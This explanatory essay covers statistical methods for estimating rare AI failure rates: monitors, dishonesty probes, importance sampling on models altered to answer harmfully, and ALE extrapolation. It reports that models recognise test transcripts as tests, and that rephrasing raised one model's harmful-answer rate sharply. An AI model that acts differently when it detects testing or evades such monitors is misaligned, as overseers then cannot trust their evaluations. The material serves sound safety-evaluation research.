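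The training failures must also resemble those that occur in use. Suppose half the training failures are blatant and half are subtle, but only 10% of those in use are blatant. The corrected odds will then be five times too high for outputs that look like blatant failures and 1.8 times too low for those that look like subtle ones. The detector may miss new kinds of failure altogether. Yang and colleagues trained a monitor on 153,581 examples, mostly of misbehaviour that is easy to construct, and found that the improvement from training did not reliably extend to unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

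Developers can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 types each occur exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance is about 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit for this chance that stays valid even if developers check it after every test and stop when it is low enough. The method can also account for differences between the tasks in testing and those in use, provided developers know what the differences are.

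Finally, the score has to behave like a probability from a correct logistic model. Suppose an overconfident detector gives log-odds twice as large as they should be. A score of 0.9999 should have been 0.99, and the corrected probability should be 1% instead of 50%. A small balanced test set would hardly reveal the error, because among 100 outputs with that score, developers would expect one non-failure if the true figure were 0.99 and almost none if it were 0.9999. The recalibration methods used for advertising could fix this, but they need enough labelled outputs from real use.

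### A few failures and thousands of negatives

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses a language model's activations as predictors. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether probes can work with very few positives.

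They trained some probes to recognise spam emails and others dishonest answers. Each training set contained either equal numbers of positives and negatives or many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the five best probes on average. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative. Recall is the share of positives a probe flags when it also flags 1% of negatives.

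| Test | Measure | Gain with 1–10 positives | Gain with 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | AUC | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Spam emails | Recall | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | AUC | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Dishonest answers | Recall | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | AUC | 0.012 | −0.011 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | Recall | −0.031 | −0.059 |

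These results broadly agree with Wang's proof that precision depends on the number of positives. By the M/(M + 1) rule, increasing the negatives per positive from 1 to 175 raises efficiency from 50% to 99%, about as much as doubling the number of positives. The gain in AUC probably disappeared with 50 or more positives because the probes already ranked most pairs correctly. The extra negatives also slightly lowered recall on text messages, so they may have made the probes more specific to emails.

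Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the positives with these examples raised AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling them with real ones. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the generator's style. Unlike copies, generated examples can add information, because the language model has already learned a lot about spam. It may have learned much less about a new kind of misbehaviour.

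The agreement with Wang's theory is only an analogy, because the theory assumes a correct model with far more records than predictors. The probes had thousands of activations as predictors, so some combination could separate a few positives from all the negatives. A penalty kept the slopes finite, as Firth's did for the tumour data. The linear probes also gave both classes equal total weight in training, so an intercept correction should treat their scores as coming from a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives, even when positives were only 10 of 1,760 records. However, the study tested only how well the probes ranked examples, not whether their scores could serve as probabilities.

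### Making a model fail more often

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 500 has a 95% chance of containing none.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much small samples can miss. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

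To estimate such rates cheaply, Angell and colleagues changed the model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then used importance sampling, which weights each harmful answer x by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ), summed over the harmful answers.

Here k is the number of sampled answers, p is an answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered model. In a hypothetical example, only two answers to a prompt are harmful, and the altered model produces 500 answers.

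| | Original probability | Altered probability | Expected number in 500 | Weight of each | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00008 | 0.19 | 95 | 0.00042 | 0.00008 |
| Answer B | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The contributions add up to 0.0001, the original model's true rate. On real prompts, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

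The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Suppose it produced answer B with a probability of only 0.0001. B would then be absent from 95% of samples, and the estimate would usually be 0.00008. When B did appear, it would have a weight of 0.2 and raise the estimate to 0.00048. The estimate would be correct on average but almost five times too high in those samples.

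### Two kinds of weight

Inverse-probability weighting in a case-control study also gives less weight to oversampled observations, and it too is unreliable when an observation's chance of selection is zero or close to it.

Case-control studies and importance sampling differ mainly in what the analyst knows beforehand. A case-control study selects people whose outcome is already known, and usually gives all cases the same weight. In importance sampling, the analyst cannot know whether an answer is harmful until the altered model has generated it, and each answer has its own weight. These weights are known exactly because the original and altered models both calculate the probabilities of their answers. Importance sampling can therefore estimate the failure rate, whereas a case-control study needs that rate, or the sampling fractions, from another source. The weights do not correct errors in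 judging which answers are harmful.

The estimated rate also applies only to one prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Estimating how often a model fails in use therefore also requires a representative sample of prompts.

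### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated failure rates before and after a developer trains a model to be safer. Such training changes the log-probability of each possible next token. ALE reverses these changes and continues past the original model in the same direction until failures are common. The position along this path is a number α, which is −1 for the safer model, 0 for the original and positive for the amplified models.

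In the main example, the model should compare two secret codes using a method that always takes the same time. It fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time could reveal something about the codes. ALE first set α to 4.5 without using any labels, by measuring how far the amplified models' outputs had moved from the original model's. At that setting, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) were failures.

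The same failures show how quickly the rate changes along the path. For each failing output, ALE calculates how fast its log-probability rises with α. The average, s, estimates the slope of the log failure rate, which ALE extends as a straight line:

log P(α) = log 0.121 + (α − 4.5) × s.

If s were 1.5, the estimated rate would be 14 per 100,000 for the original model and 3 per 100,000 for the safer one. Over this distance, an error of only 0.2 in the slope would make the estimate for the safer model wrong by a factor of three.

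Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Each batch had 1,024 labelled outputs, whereas direct counts of the rarest failures could take hundreds of thousands of outputs. The team also applied importance sampling to the same batches. The table gives rates per 100,000 for five of the 12 harder tests, in which the model wrote whole functions. Coverage is the share of the target model's failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified model's failures.

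| Coverage | Direct count | ALE's straight line | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 10 | 9 | 110 |
| 12% | 8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 390 | 1,960 | 515 |
| 94% | 9 | 17 | 7 |

Importance sampling worked well when coverage was high but could be badly wrong when coverage was low, as in the example with answer B. The straight line did better at low coverage, though it also had large errors. An auditor cannot tell which situation applies, because measuring coverage requires the direct count that ALE is meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is at least a warning. The evidence comes from versions of a single model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts. ALE needs the token probabilities of both versions.

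### Sampling only the original model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They generate many answers at once, pausing at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. They then add copies to groups with few answers and reduce the number in crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same.

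Suppose eight unfinished answers each have weight 1/8, and only one seems to be heading towards a failure. The method might continue four copies of that answer, each with weight 1/32, and four of the other seven, each with weight 7/32. If two of the copies fail and nothing else does, the estimated failure rate is 2/32, or 6.25%. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average whatever the grouping, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

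One test of the method used a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, the model produced about 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000 samples. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one of the best settings gave an average estimate of 1.25 per 100,000. The standard deviation between runs was 2.07, larger than the rate itself, so a single run could be far off. Direct sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the method was about twice as efficient. With random groups, it was less efficient than direct sampling, and 91% of runs found no toxic stories.

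The samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of a toxic story, which raised the directly counted rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates from the old samples were 28.5 to 29.5 with their best settings and 12.1 with Angell and colleagues' method. A model altered to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce others. A weighted ensemble is more like the subcohort in the study of acutely ill children, which could be used for any outcome.

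### Choosing harmless conversations

Under the study-base principle, controls should be conversations that would have entered the dataset if they had gone wrong. Harmless conversations from real users don't meet this condition when the failures come from artificial tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If all the failures came from tests and all the controls from real traffic, the odds ratio between being classified as a test and failing would be about 1,600, even if looking like a test had no effect on failure. A failure detector could score well on such data by recognising tests.

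Taking both groups from the same source avoids this, but the false alarm rate may still differ in real traffic. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* trained probes on synthetic conversations. The probes reached an AUC of 0.935 on unfamiliar tests and rarely flagged natural, harmless conversations. This is direct evidence that training on synthetic text can work, at least for the five kinds of misbehaviour in the study.

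### Unnoticed failures among the controls

Some apparent non-failures are failures that nobody noticed. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the notes had no effect because the check was based only on crashes and a few fixed rules.

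Suppose 60% of failures and 20% of true non-failures involve a change to the order, which gives an odds ratio of 6. If a quarter of the controls are unnoticed failures, 30% of the controls involve a change, and the odds ratio falls to 3.5. If only one control in 10,000 is a failure, the odds ratio barely changes. A random sample of all traffic can therefore serve as controls when failures are truly rare, as in case-base sampling.

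If these labels tend to miss one kind of failure, a detector trained on them would also learn to treat that kind as normal. Zhang and colleagues found that automated judging was better at catching errors visible in a single reply, such as using the wrong language, than errors that involve several turns, such as losing track of the order.

Unnoticed failures also distort the failure rate used in the intercept correction. If a check never raises false alarms, the true rate is the observed rate divided by the check's sensitivity. In an earlier batch, the check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, a sensitivity of 22%, so the true rate would be 4.5 times the observed one. The 95% interval for the sensitivity is 6% to 55%, which corresponds to multiples from about 16 down to 2. If the check catches nothing, the calculation is zero divided by zero, and people have to review some of the conversations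 that passed, as the expert pathologist reviewed Wilms tumours that had been classified locally as favourable.

### What researchers have tested

Direct counts support importance sampling, ALE and the weighted ensemble, but mostly for fixed prompts and fairly small models. OpenAI's post-release measurements support using random samples of traffic to predict whether failures will become more or less common. The probe experiments support keeping extra negatives when positives are very scarce.

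Applying the intercept correction to failure detectors and estimating odds ratios from failure-enriched datasets both still rest on analogy with medicine. The algebra is the same for transcripts as for patients, but none of these studies tests whether its assumptions hold for a deployed detector.

OpenAI's data would allow such a check. Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4. At a rate of 63.4 per 100,000, these would include about 440 cases of harassment. Developers could train a detector on half of these cases and an equal number of other replies, then correct its scores for that sampling. The corrected probabilities for the remaining replies should add up to about 220, the number of cases left. Researchers test the Gail model the same way.
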